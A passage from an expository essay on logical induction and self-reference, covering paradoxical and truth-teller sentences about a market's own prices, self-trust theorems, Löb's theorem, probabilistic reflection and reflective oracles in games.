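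Traders can exploit a wrong price for ψ on the day itself because a strategy takes the day's prices as an input. A trader therefore doesn't have to compute those prices, which she could never do in the time she has. Her strategy can buy ψ when φ costs clearly more than 70 cents and sell ψ when φ costs clearly less. She profits either way once the prover settles ψ, so the market must eventually price ψ correctly.

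The market learns other patterns in the same way. If an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1 dollar, however long its proof is. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

The introspection theorem states how accurate the market becomes about its own prices. It uses an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ and, for each day, an interval from aₙ to bₙ. The ends of the interval may themselves depend continuously on market prices. Choose any efficiently computable sequence of positive margins δₙ that tends to 0. Then there are positive errors εₙ, also tending to 0, such that on every day n:

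- If Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the market gives "φₙ costs between aₙ and bₙ today" a probability above 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is at most aₙ − δₙ or at least bₙ + δₙ, the market gives that claim a probability below εₙ.

For example, let the interval run from 40 to 60 cents and let δₙ be 1/n, so the margin on day 100 is 1 cent. If φ₁₀₀ costs between 41 and 59 cents, the market gives a high probability to the true claim that its price is in the interval. If φ₁₀₀ costs 39 cents or less, or 61 cents or more, the market gives that claim a low probability. Between 39 and 41 cents, and between 59 and 61, the theorem doesn't restrict the probability. How high or low the probabilities must be depends on ε₁₀₀, whose value the theorem doesn't give. The proof defines εₙ as 1/n plus the market's error on day n, as counted by the trader's indicator, and then shows that this error tends to 0.

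The margins are needed because traders respond only gradually near the ends of the interval. Suppose φ costs 70.5 cents, and a trader buys Ind_0.02(Pₙ(φ) > 0.7) shares, or a quarter of a share, of ψ, the claim that φ costs more than 70 cents. If someone else sells 0.3 of a share of ψ at every price, the combined order is a sale, and the price of ψ drops to 0 even though ψ is true. If φ costs 72 cents, the first trader buys a full share of ψ, which is more than the other trader sells, and the price of ψ goes to 1 dollar.

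### Sure of the price but not of the side

Both theorems apply to the paradoxical sentence χₙ with threshold 0.8. Its price tends to 80 cents, so it eventually stays well inside the interval from 79 to 81. By the introspection theorem, the market then assigns probability close to 1 to the statement that the price is in this interval. However, its probability that χₙ costs less than 80 cents tends to only 0.8, because that statement is provably equivalent to χₙ and traders keep the prices of the two sentences close together.

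The market assigns a probability of about 0.8 to the price being between 79 and 80 cents, and about 0.2 to its being from 80 to 81. These probabilities are consistent because they add up to 1, the probability of the whole interval. Narrowing the interval, even to 2⁻ⁿ on either side of 80 cents, does not change the split between the lower and upper halves.

The introspection theorem doesn't settle which side of 80 cents the price is on unless the price is at least δₙ away, because 80 cents is an end of the interval in question. But if the price were more than δₙ below 80 cents on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on those days, and by the theorem its price would then be close to a dollar, not below 80 cents. For a similar reason, the price can be more than δₙ above 80 cents on only finitely many days.

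In decimal notation, a price just below 0.8 begins 0.7999…, and a price just above it begins 0.8000…. The market therefore assigns probability about 0.8 to the first decimal digit being 7 and about 0.2 to its being 8. The second and third digits are each 9 with probability about 0.8 and 0 with probability about 0.2. The digits are strongly correlated, because a 7 in the first place almost certainly means a long run of 9s after it. The digits that determine whether the price is above or below 0.8 come after the run, where the price first differs from exactly 0.8. On late days, that place is further along than any an efficient program could specify.

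Uncertainty about which side of 0.8 the price is on barely affects the market's estimate of the price. Garrabrant and colleagues define the market's expectation of a quantity X between 0 and 1 on day n as the average of its probabilities for the n claims X > 0, X > 1/n, X > 2/n, and so on up to X > (n − 1)/n. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that n = 10, X is the price of χ₁₀, and the market has already learned the pattern. The eight claims from X > 0 to X > 0.7 are nearly certain and contribute 0.8 in total. The claim X > 0.8 has a probability of at most about 0.2, so it contributes at most 0.02, and X > 0.9 contributes almost nothing. The expectation is therefore between about 0.80 and 0.82. The uncertain claim has a weight of 1/n, so it matters less as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove in general that the market's expectation of its own price for φₙ approaches that price.

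Each χₙ is either true or false, so one way to test the probability 0.8 is to check how often the sentences turn out true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ has 0.8 as a limit point. The proportion keeps returning as close to 0.8 as one likes, but it may drift away in between because the market may price a long run of sentences before anyone learns whether the first one was true.

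A stronger result holds when the answers arrive soon enough. Suppose an efficient rule selects days spaced so widely that computing whether each day's χₙ is true takes no more steps than about the number of the next selected day. The proportion of true sentences among these χₙ then converges to 0.8. Someone who bought one share at about 80 cents on each of these days would gain about 20 cents four times out of five and lose about 80 cents one time out of five, so on average she would break even. A trader can't use either result to predict whether χₙ will be true on a particular day.

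### Reading a price to finite precision

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a woman whose friend owns a high-precision brain scanner. The friend asks her how likely it is that she will give this very claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow. If she becomes confident that the claim is true, her probability is above 80%, which would make the claim false, so she should lower it. If she becomes confident that the claim is false, her probability is below 80%, which would make the claim true, so she should raise it. She ends up so close to 80% that she can't tell what the scanner will report, and she thinks there is about an 80% chance it will report that the claim is true.

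The scanner reads her probability more precisely than she can. Similarly, the comparison in χₙ distinguishes prices more finely than any continuous trader's response does. Traders can become more sensitive to small price differences every day, but the price still gets too close to p for any of them to profit from the difference.

The image is less helpful for understanding how the market-maker finds the price. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the person's probability as oscillating until it is near 80%. But repeated adjustment failed to find the clearing price for A and B, and the market-maker uses a brute-force search instead.

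A reasoner with more computing power can tell which side of the threshold the price is on. Suppose the threshold is one half, and let f(n) be the time needed to compute Pₙ(χₙ). We can build a second market by the same method, but allow its traders a running time polynomial in f(n). One of these traders can compute the first market's price exactly, then buy χₙ if it is true and sell it if it is false. The second market's price for χₙ must therefore approach 1 dollar on days when χₙ is true and 0 on days when it is false. Both markets are logical inductors over the same theorem-prover, because the second resists every trader that the first resists, and more. The second market is just as uncertain about paradoxical sentences that refer to its own prices as the first is about χₙ.

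An efficient trader could exploit the average of the two markets, even though no efficient trader exploits either market alone. The average price of χₙ would be near 75 cents when χₙ is true and near 25 cents when it is false. The trader could buy when the price is near 75 cents and sell when it is near 25, making about 25 cents a share each time.

### The truth-teller

The truth-teller sentence reverses the comparison. For each day n, the axioms prove:

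τₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(τₙ) ≥ p.

A share of the truth-teller τₙ pays a dollar if it costs p or more and nothing if it costs less. This payout function has two fixed points, whereas the paradoxical sentence's has none. If the price is 0, τₙ is false and a share is worth 0, and if the price is 1 dollar, τₙ is true and a share is worth a dollar.

Let the threshold p be one half. If τₙ costs 30 cents, it is false, and a seller makes 30 cents a share. If it costs 70 cents, it is true, and a buyer makes 30 cents a share. If either mistake happened on infinitely many days, a trader could exploit it by waiting for each trade to settle before making the next, as before. Affine provability induction implies that on late days the price must be close to 0, the threshold or 1 dollar. The lemma doesn't require the price to be near the same one of these values every day, since each day has its own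 sentence.

A price close to 0 leaves sellers almost nothing to gain, and buyers lose what little they pay. But the price can't always be exactly 0 if the number of unsettled truth-tellers grows without limit as the theorem-prover falls behind, and on each day some plausible world makes all of them true. A trader who took a free share every day would then have an unlimited possible gain and no possible loss, which is enough to exploit the market, even though every share will turn out worthless. A price of 1/n² dollars on day n has the same problem, because buying one share a day would cost less than 1.65 dollars in total. The price must tend to 0 without making such a collection this cheap. The same argument, with selling in place of buying, applies to prices near 1 dollar.

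If τₙ cost exactly the threshold price of 50 cents every day, it would always be true, and a trader who bought it without looking at the price would make 50 cents a share. If it always cost slightly less, it would always be false, and a trader who sold it every day would make nearly as much. A price that stays near 50 cents can therefore avoid exploitation only if it falls on both sides of the threshold, with the sentence true about half the time and no pattern that an efficient trader can use.

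A small market shows how this might happen. One trader sells τₙ below 50 cents and buys it above, ordering (q − 0.5)/0.02 shares at a price of q dollars, capped at plus or minus 1. If she trades alone, three prices are safe for the market-maker: 0, where she sells for nothing; 50 cents, where she orders nothing; and 1 dollar, where she buys at the maximum price. If another trader, B, buys 0.3 of a share at every price, 0 and 1 dollar remain safe, but the middle price moves to 49.4 cents, where she sells B the 0.3 of a share. At this price τₙ is false, and B loses 14.82 cents. If B sells 0.3 of a share instead, the middle price is 50.6 cents, τₙ is true, and B again loses 14.82 cents. As with the paradoxical sentence, a constant order moves the middle price to the side of 50 cents where that order loses money.

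The middle price is unstable, meaning that a small move away from it grows. At 49.5 cents, B buys and the combined order is a purchase of 0.05 of a share, so a market-maker that adjusted the price in response to demand would keep raising it to 1 dollar. From 49.3 cents, it would lower the price to 0. But the logical induction criterion doesn't require this kind of stability. The market-maker in logical induction finds prices by brute force rather than by gradual adjustment, so it could post the middle price.

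The criterion therefore allows all three prices in this example, and details of the algorithm determine which one it posts. It posts 0 if its search tries low prices first and 1 dollar if it tries high prices first. The traders' weights also matter. Suppose B buys two shares at every price. The other trader never sells more than one, so the combined order is always a purchase, and only a price of 1 dollar is safe. τₙ is then true, and B gets all his money back. A large constant purchase can thus make a truth-teller true, whereas the same purchase of the paradoxical sentence loses everything spent on it.

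The restriction to prices near 0, near the threshold or near 1 dollar is proved for every logical inductor, but the claim that different logical inductors can settle on different ones rests only on an argument from how the algorithm works. The example has one sentence and two traders. The full algorithm has to balance many traders' orders on many sentences, and those orders might rule out some of the three prices on a given day. It is especially uncertain whether a full logical inductor could keep the truth-teller near its threshold forever. If all other prices are held fixed, a clearing price exists near the threshold on any day when the combined order is a sale just below the threshold and a purchase just above it. But the other prices can move too, so a proof would have to show that suitable prices for all the sentences exist together on every late day.

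## Sentences about the reasoner's future prices

A sentence can refer to a price on a later day just as it can refer to today's price. The right price for such a sentence depends on how much the reasoner should rely on opinions it has not yet formed.

### Deferring to a later opinion

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this in "Belief and the Will" (1984). His reflection principle requires that

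Pr_now(A | Pr_later(A) = r) = r.

A person should give A probability r today, on the supposition that she will give it probability r tomorrow. For example, if she is certain that tomorrow she will be 90% sure of rain at the weekend, she should be 90% sure now.

Van Fraassen (1995) describes most of the critics' examples as resembling the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would derange him. Someone who expects to be drunk tonight and to feel sure that she can drive has no reason to feel sure of it this morning. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads the original principle as about learning, or favourable changes of opinion in general, and on that reading neither case counts against it.

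The principle has a weaker consequence about averages. If a person thinks it equally likely that her later probability will be 0.9 or 0.3, her probability now should be 0.6. For someone who changes her mind only by observing evidence and applying Bayes' rule, this follows from the probability axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a detective who may find evidence e against Miss Scarlet tomorrow. Her probability of Scarlet's guilt today is already a mixture of the two probabilities she might have tomorrow:

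Pr(Scarlet) = Pr(Scarlet | e) Pr(e) + Pr(Scarlet | not e) Pr(not e).

This derivation doesn't apply to a reasoner who is unsure about a digit of π, because she changes her mind by calculating rather than by observing. In a logical inductor, the result comes from trading instead.

### Today's price and the expected later price

Let φₙ be an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, and let f(n) be some day after day n. The function f may grow as fast as one likes, provided that computing f(n) takes a number of steps at most polynomial in f(n) itself. The choices n + 1, 2n and 2ⁿ all qualify. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in every logical inductor the difference

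Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ("the price of φₙ on day f(n)")

tends to 0, where Eₙ is the market's expectation on day n. Today's price therefore approaches today's expectation of the later price.

If this fails, a trader can profit. The expectation is the price of a bundle containing 1/n of a share in each of the claims that the later price exceeds 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on. Suppose that on infinitely many days φₙ costs 40 cents and the bundle costs 50. The trader buys a share of φₙ, sells the bundle and has 10 cents left over. On day f(n), the claims in the bundle are about that day's price of φₙ, and the earlier results about same-day prices imply that the bundle and φₙ now cost nearly the same. If φₙ has risen to 70 cents or fallen to 20, so has the bundle. She reverses both trades at almost no net cost and keeps the 10 cents. She then owns and owes no shares, so her profit is the same in every world, even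 if no proof ever decides φₙ.

A trader who buys now to sell later at a higher price has to limit how many of these trades she has open, as the traders in paradoxical sentences did. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who spends a dollar every day on something she will sell for two dollars, but who can't sell the purchase of day n until day 4n. By day n she has spent n dollars and taken in only n/2, so her debt grows without limit even though she doubles her money on every purchase.

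The general result behind this argument is the preemptive learning theorem. If, for every large n, the price of φₙ will be at least b on some day after day n, then for large n its price on day n must already be at least about b. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying φₙ on day n and reselling it later. The same holds for upper bounds, with the trader selling first and buying back later.

The theorem rules out only price movements whose direction the market could have anticipated, so large movements are still possible. The claim that some remote digit of π is a 7 may cost 10 cents today and move to 0 or 1 dollar once someone has computed the digit. The expected later price is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 dollar, which is still 10 cents.

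### The self-trust theorem

A reasoner's current probability for a sentence can equal the average she expects of her later probabilities even if she completely distrusts them. Suppose she gives φ a probability of 0.5 today and thinks her later probability is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Her current probability matches the expected average, but she might be convinced that φ is true exactly when her later probability is 0.1, and so expect to be badly wrong in either case. Ruling this out requires a statement about particular later probabilities, as in van Fraassen's principle.

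Choose a threshold pₙ and a ramp width δₙ for each day. Let wₙ be the continuous threshold indicator for "φₙ costs more than pₙ on day f(n)", with a ramp of that width. The self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues states that

Eₙ(φₙ × wₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ), up to an error that tends to 0,

where φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

For example, suppose the threshold is 70 cents and the ramp is 10 cents wide. Suppose also that the market gives a probability of 0.2 to φₙ costing more than 80 cents later, and 0.8 to its costing less than 70. Then Eₙ(wₙ) is about 0.2, and by the theorem the market must give a probability of at least about 0.14 to φₙ being true *and* expensive later. The market's probability for φₙ, conditional on φₙ being expensive later, is therefore at least about 0.14/0.2 = 0.7, even if φₙ costs only 20 cents today.

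The division is informative only while Eₙ(wₙ) stays above some fixed positive amount. If the probability of a later price above the threshold tends to 0, both sides of the inequality also tend to 0, and it holds whatever probabilities the market would assign given such a price.

The proof starts on day f(n), when the price in question is known. An order for wₙ shares of φₙ then costs wₙ times the price, which is at least wₙ × pₙ because wₙ is 0 unless the price is above pₙ. Preemptive learning extends this inequality back to day n. The proof requires traders to be able to order wₙ shares on day f(n), which the rules allow only because wₙ changes continuously with that day's price.

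This theorem constrains prices only in the long run, so Ulysses is not a counterexample to it. An efficient trader that could recognise recurring absurd prices would exploit them. The criterion therefore excludes lasting derangement by definition, much as Spohn's reading restricts reflection to favourable changes.

### A sentence about its own later price

Paradoxical sentences are a harder test, because here the later price can't be right. For each day n, let κₙ be a sentence for which the axioms prove:

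κₙ is true if and only if P₂ₙ(κₙ) < 1/2.

The sentence κ₁₀, for instance, is true if and only if its price on day 20 is below 50 cents. The diagonal lemma guarantees that such sentences exist, as it did for χₙ.

A low price for κ₁₀ on day 10 doesn't make κ₁₀ true, so the traders who profited from mispriced χₙ don't yet have a sure bet. We can derive the day-10 price in two steps.

1. On day 2n, κₙ is an ordinary paradoxical sentence about that day's price. By the paradox resistance theorem, P₂ₙ(κₙ) tends to 1/2. (That theorem needs one sentence for every day, and ordinary paradoxical sentences can fill the odd days.)
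2. Every late κₙ will therefore cost about 50 cents on day 2n. By preemptive learning, it must cost about 50 cents on day n.

So Pₙ(κₙ) also tends to 1/2. If κₙ cost 40 cents on infinitely many days n, a trader could buy it and resell it on day 2n for about 50 cents, without knowing whether it was true. With a threshold p instead of one half, the same two steps show that the price tends to p.

Self-trust with a sharp threshold would require that, given that κₙ costs at least 50 cents on day 2n, today's probability for κₙ is at least one half. But κₙ is false whenever it costs that much on day 2n, so the axioms refute the conjunction "κₙ is true and costs at least 50 cents on day 2n", and the conjunction's price tends to 0. The market gives a probability of about one half to κₙ costing at least 50 cents on day 2n, since that is the negation of κₙ. Sharp self-trust therefore fails, because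 it would require the conjunction's price to be at least about ½ × ½, or a quarter.

It would also be a bad rule, because someone who learns that κₙ will cost 50 cents or more has learned that κₙ is false, and should not defer to that price.

With a ramp that starts at 50 cents, κₙ is false whenever wₙ is above 0, so the left side of the inequality is again 0. By the theorem, Eₙ(wₙ) must then approach 0 too, so the market eventually assigns almost no probability to the later price being noticeably above 50 cents. The cases that made the sharp rule fail still occur, but the later price is so close to the threshold that the ramp gives them almost no weight.

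The market still trusts its later prices when the threshold is just below 50 cents. Suppose p is 0.49 and the ramp is half a cent wide. The later price is almost certain to be within half a cent of 50, where wₙ is 1 on both sides of 50. The left side is then about the price of κₙ, which is 0.5, and the right side is about 0.49. Garrabrant and colleagues summarise the difference by comparing two conditional probabilities. The market gives κₙ a very low probability given that its price will be exactly 50 cents, but a probability of roughly one half given that its price will be extremely close to 50 cents. Christiano and co-authors had earlier avoided a similar failure with a reflection principle that uses open intervals.

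### Löb's theorem

A reasoner who accepts only proofs finds it much harder to trust herself. To trust herself about a sentence φ, she must prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory that includes arithmetic can prove this only if it can already prove φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes the consequence: a proof system can trust itself only about sentences it can already prove.

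The proof uses another self-referential sentence. Write □A for "the theory proves A". Three facts about proofs matter:

- If the theory proves A, it also proves □A.
- The theory proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- The theory proves that □A implies □□A.

Suppose the theory proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ ("if this sentence is provable, then φ").

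1. Since the theory proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), the first two facts let it prove that □ψ implies □(□ψ → φ), and hence that □ψ and □□ψ together imply □φ.
2. By the third fact, □ψ already implies □□ψ, so □ψ implies □φ.
3. The theory trusts itself about φ, so □ψ implies φ.
4. "□ψ implies φ" is equivalent to ψ, so the theory has proved ψ. It therefore proves □ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

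*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the argument from formal proof to logics in which □ means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". Several standard ones, including S4, S5 and KD45, satisfy the three conditions and become inconsistent when the language contains self-referential sentences. S4 and S5, for example, have "if the agent knows φ, then φ" as an axiom for every φ, so by Löb's theorem they prove every sentence.

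We can see why a logical inductor avoids this problem by replacing "is provable" in Löb's sentence with "costs more than 90 cents on day 2n" and letting φ be "0 = 1". This gives "if this sentence costs more than 90 cents on day 2n, then 0 = 1", which is true exactly when the sentence costs 90 cents or less that day. Apart from what happens at exactly 90 cents, this is a paradoxical sentence with a threshold of 90 cents, so by the same reasoning its price tends to 90 cents, while the price of "0 = 1" stays near 0.

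Löb's argument fails at step 2. A theory that proves ψ always proves that it proves ψ. But when ψ costs a tiny fraction of a cent more than 90 cents, the market need not assign a high probability to "ψ costs more than 90 cents", because the introspection theorem requires a margin. If the price were above 90 cents by a fixed margin on infinitely many days, the market would assign this a probability near 1 on those days, and "0 = 1" would have to cost about 90 cents. This doesn't happen because the price stays close to the threshold.

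*Formalizing the presumption of independence* reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion about a different kind of reasoner, one that estimates quantities from arguments that later arguments can overturn. Suppose such a reasoner learns that a good argument for a large value of X exists, but hasn't seen the argument. If it trusts itself, it should raise its estimate of X at once. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, and the paper describes such self-trust as plausible but doesn't prove that any reasoner of this kind has it.

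The market's gains are also limited for consistency. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then for any computable function g, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic comes to give a probability near 1 to "no proof of a contradiction has g(n) or fewer symbols". The price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the result about bounded proofs is unimpressive alone, since a program that assumed every theory consistent until it found a contradiction would do as well. They add that if an efficient program lists a sequence of inconsistent theories, the price of "the nth theory is consistent" on day n tends to 0, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long for the prover to have found.

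### From trusting beliefs to trusting actions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) studied how Löb's theorem affects an agent that builds a successor, a problem that became known as the Löbian obstacle. An agent that may act only on proofs must prove that whatever its successor proves is true, and it can't do this if the successor uses the same theory. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses a machine that faces the same requirement when it considers rewriting its own code.

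That paper distinguishes trust in a successor's thinking from trust in its actions. The problem is easier if the first agent forbids the second to act and uses it only to prove theorems. If the second agent acts independently, the first has to establish that those actions will achieve its goal. This is possible in some cases. The paper cites two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each can prove that activating the next is justified, without their deductive power ever falling below a chosen level.

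The self-trust theorem relates the market's current prices to its later prices. It doesn't cover action, because a logical inductor only sets prices. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that agents give up little by relying on probabilities, because a proof about the outside world depends on assumed prior probabilities and is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. But an agent would still need a rule for turning probabilities into choices, and it would have to make each choice on a definite day. The theorem gives no date by which the market's trust in its later prices is accurate, so an agent can't use it to decide whether to hand over control on day 1,000.

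A rule for choosing would also have to compare an action with its alternatives, including those the agent will not take. Once the theorem-prover has shown that a deterministic agent will not take some action, the price of "the agent takes this action" tends to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues give no guarantee that probabilities conditional on such a refuted sentence are reasonable. An agent that consulted the market about whether to hand over control could therefore get a worthless estimate for the option it was going to reject.

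## Other methods: open intervals, randomised answers and calibrated forecasts

Logical induction handles paradoxical sentences by making traders respond gradually to prices. Three older approaches to the same problem each gave up exactness in a different way.

### Open intervals

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, looked for a single assignment of probabilities to all sentences, with no market and no days. Tarski's theorem shows that a language can't contain its own truth predicate. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which announced the result, lists two familiar responses. One is to discuss truth only in a separate, richer language. The other is to count the liar sentence as neither true nor false, but then many harmless sentences lose their truth values too, and the language can't express which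 ones. Christiano and co-authors instead put a probability function into the language.

They require this function P to be coherent, which the online *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains in terms of models. A model is a mathematical structure that makes every axiom true and every other sentence either true or false. P is coherent if a total weight of 1 can be spread over the models so that P(φ) is always the weight of those in which φ is true. Every theorem then has probability 1.

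The language also gets a symbol for P, and what P implies about that symbol should be correct. The obvious requirement is that, for all rational numbers a and b,

if a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, then P("a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b") = 1.

No coherent probability assignment P can be certain of every true statement about whether its own probabilities are below a given bound. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when P(G) < 1/2. If P(G) < 1/2, P must be certain of that and therefore of G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) ≥ 1/2, P must be certain of that and therefore that G is false, so P(G) = 0, which is also a contradiction.

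The *probabilistic reflection principle* of Christiano and co-authors changes only the inequality signs:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

Values of P(G) below or above 1/2 still lead to a contradiction, by the same reasoning, but 1/2 itself is now possible. Every open interval that contains 1/2 also contains numbers on both sides of it, so P must assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is within a millionth of 1/2, but not to the statement that P(G) is at least 1/2. G therefore gets a probability of exactly 1/2, whereas the price of χₙ in a logical inductor only tends to 1/2.

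A drawback of this approach is that it requires infinitesimals. Since P(G) = 1/2, half the weight lies on models in which "P(G) < 1/2" is true. But P also assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) differs from 1/2 by less than 1/10, and likewise for 1/100 and so on. In those models, P(G) must therefore be less than 1/2 by a positive amount smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. These infinitesimal amounts play the same role as very late decimal digits in a logical inductor.

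With a threshold of 1, P assigns probability 1 to a false statement about itself. Let H be true exactly when P(H) < 1. If P(H) were below 1, P would have to assign probability 1 to that fact and hence to H, which is a contradiction. So P(H) = 1 and H is false, although P's error about its own value is infinitesimal. A market can avoid this error because the price of "this sentence costs less than a dollar today" can approach a dollar day after day without reaching it, which makes the sentence true every day.

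*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) uses a sentence much like H, "my probability is not 1", to show that a principle of self-knowledge is inconsistent with a short list of basic axioms. The principle is that if φ has probability 1, then "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1. The open-interval principle avoids the inconsistency because, when P(φ) = 1, it requires certainty only that P(φ) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on.

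### Why a suitable P exists

The existence proof resembles the earlier one for traders who accept a range of orders at one price. For any coherent P, collect all the true statements of the form "a < P(φ) < b". Call another coherent function P′ *well informed about P* if it gives each of these statements probability 1. The proof needs a P that is well informed about itself, and an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem supplies one because three conditions hold:

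- For every P, some P′ is well informed about it. Take any model of the axioms, let the new symbol stand for P there, and give that model all the weight.
- A mixture of two functions that are well informed about P is also well informed about P.
- The property survives limits. Suppose P₁, P₂, … approach P, and functions P′₁, P′₂, …, each well informed about its partner, approach P′. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) for every large n. Each later P′ₙ then gives "a < P(φ) < b" probability 1, and so does P′.

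Closed intervals fail the third condition. If Pₙ(φ) is 1/2 − 1/n, the limit 1/2 lies in the closed interval from 1/2 to 1, but every Pₙ(φ) lies outside it, so P′ need not be certain that the probability of φ is in that interval.

No program can compute P. Such a program would separate provable sentences from refutable ones, because P gives the former probability 1 and the latter 0, and it would also give an answer for every other sentence. No program can do that for a consistent theory that includes arithmetic. P is also logically omniscient. It gives the claim about the 87,653rd digit of π a probability of 0 or 1 from the outset, so it can't represent the uncertainty of someone who hasn't finished calculating the digit.

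P satisfies the reflection principle but can't assign probability 1 to the claim that it does. The argument that P(H) = 1 used only coherence and reflection. If P assigned probability 1 to having both properties, it would also have to assign probability 1 to the statement that P(H) = 1, and therefore to H being false. This contradicts P(H) = 1. An online post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, proves that P can't even assign a positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. This ruled out a plan to start with a small probability for that claim and strengthen P by repeatedly conditioning on it.

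### An oracle that answers at random

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, give programs an imaginary device to consult instead. The programs may toss coins, and they may ask an oracle questions about any such program, including themselves. A question consists of a program M and a rational number p, and asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. For programs that are sure to finish and return 0 or 1, the oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules:

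- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Each answer is a fresh draw, independent of all others, even when two programs ask the same question.

The paradox now becomes a program M that asks whether it returns 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the answer is yes with probability q, M returns 1 with probability 1 − q.

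- If 1 − q is above one half, the oracle must always answer yes. Then q = 1, and M never returns 1.
- If 1 − q is below one half, the oracle must always answer no. Then q = 0, and M always returns 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so q must be one half. The rules allow any odds at the threshold, but this program is at the threshold only if the odds are even.

A program can't defeat the oracle by querying it more times. Suppose M queries it twice and returns 1 only if both answers are no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, M returns 1 with probability (1 − q)². Even odds no longer work, because they would make this probability one quarter. The oracle must instead answer yes with a probability of about 0.29, which makes (1 − q)² equal to one half again.

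Suitable odds exist because a program's chance of returning 1 changes continuously with the oracle's odds, even though the program's output jumps between values. A logical inductor needs a rule to exclude traders whose orders jump, but programs here may jump because the oracle's random answers smooth out the result. The general existence proof again uses Kakutani's theorem, applied to a list of the oracle's odds and the programs' chances. At the threshold, any q from 0 to 1 is acceptable, which corresponds to the vertical line in the graph of the jumping trader's orders.

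The truth-teller also has a counterpart, in which M returns 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. Here q can be 0, one half or 1. These match the three values at which a truth-teller's price can settle, and again the rules don't determine which one q takes.

Fallenstein and colleagues designed the oracle for games. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs and each correctly predicts the other, no pair of choices is stable. With a reflective oracle, each player asks the oracle which action has the higher expected payoff and follows the answer. The first player then always shows heads if the second is more likely to show heads, and the second always shows tails if the first is more likely to show heads. The only consistent outcome is that each player shows heads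 with probability one half, so the oracle answers each of them at random with equal odds. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only her own. They prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a game arises from some reflective oracle.

They also go in the other direction and turn questions to the oracle into a game. For the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the game has three players:

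1. The main player's probability of choosing 1 stands for q. Choosing 0 pays her one half, and choosing 1 pays her whatever M returns.
2. A second player's choice stands for the answer that M receives. The main player can't fill this role herself, because whenever she chose 1, M would receive a yes.
3. The third player plays a variant of Matching Pennies against the second, with payoffs that force the second to choose 1 exactly as often as the main player does.

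At equilibrium, q is one half. Any method of finding Nash equilibria therefore also finds the oracle's odds, provided that the set of questions is finite, the questions refer only to each other, and the programs have a fixed limit on how many times they query the oracle.

An oracle for *all* questions isn't computable, by nearly the same argument as for P, since it would separate programs that return 1 from programs that return 0 and also give an answer for every other program. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) credits Leike and colleagues (2016) with showing that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's odds, though its output never shows how close they are.

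Recent work uses these oracles to study players who learn about each other. A Bayesian player can learn an opponent's strategy only if she gives it positive probability at the start, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to satisfy for both players at once, because each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs about the other's. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses a reflective oracle to construct a class of strategies that satisfies it, so the players' strategies eventually come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the approach to agents that also predict their own actions, and introduces a variant called a reflective universal inductor.

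All the players in these results consult the same oracle, an assumption that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* calls critical and hard to justify. The rules leave many of the oracle's answers open, as the truth-teller program shows, so two players with different oracles could each expect a different equilibrium of the same game.

### Forecasts that an adversary can read

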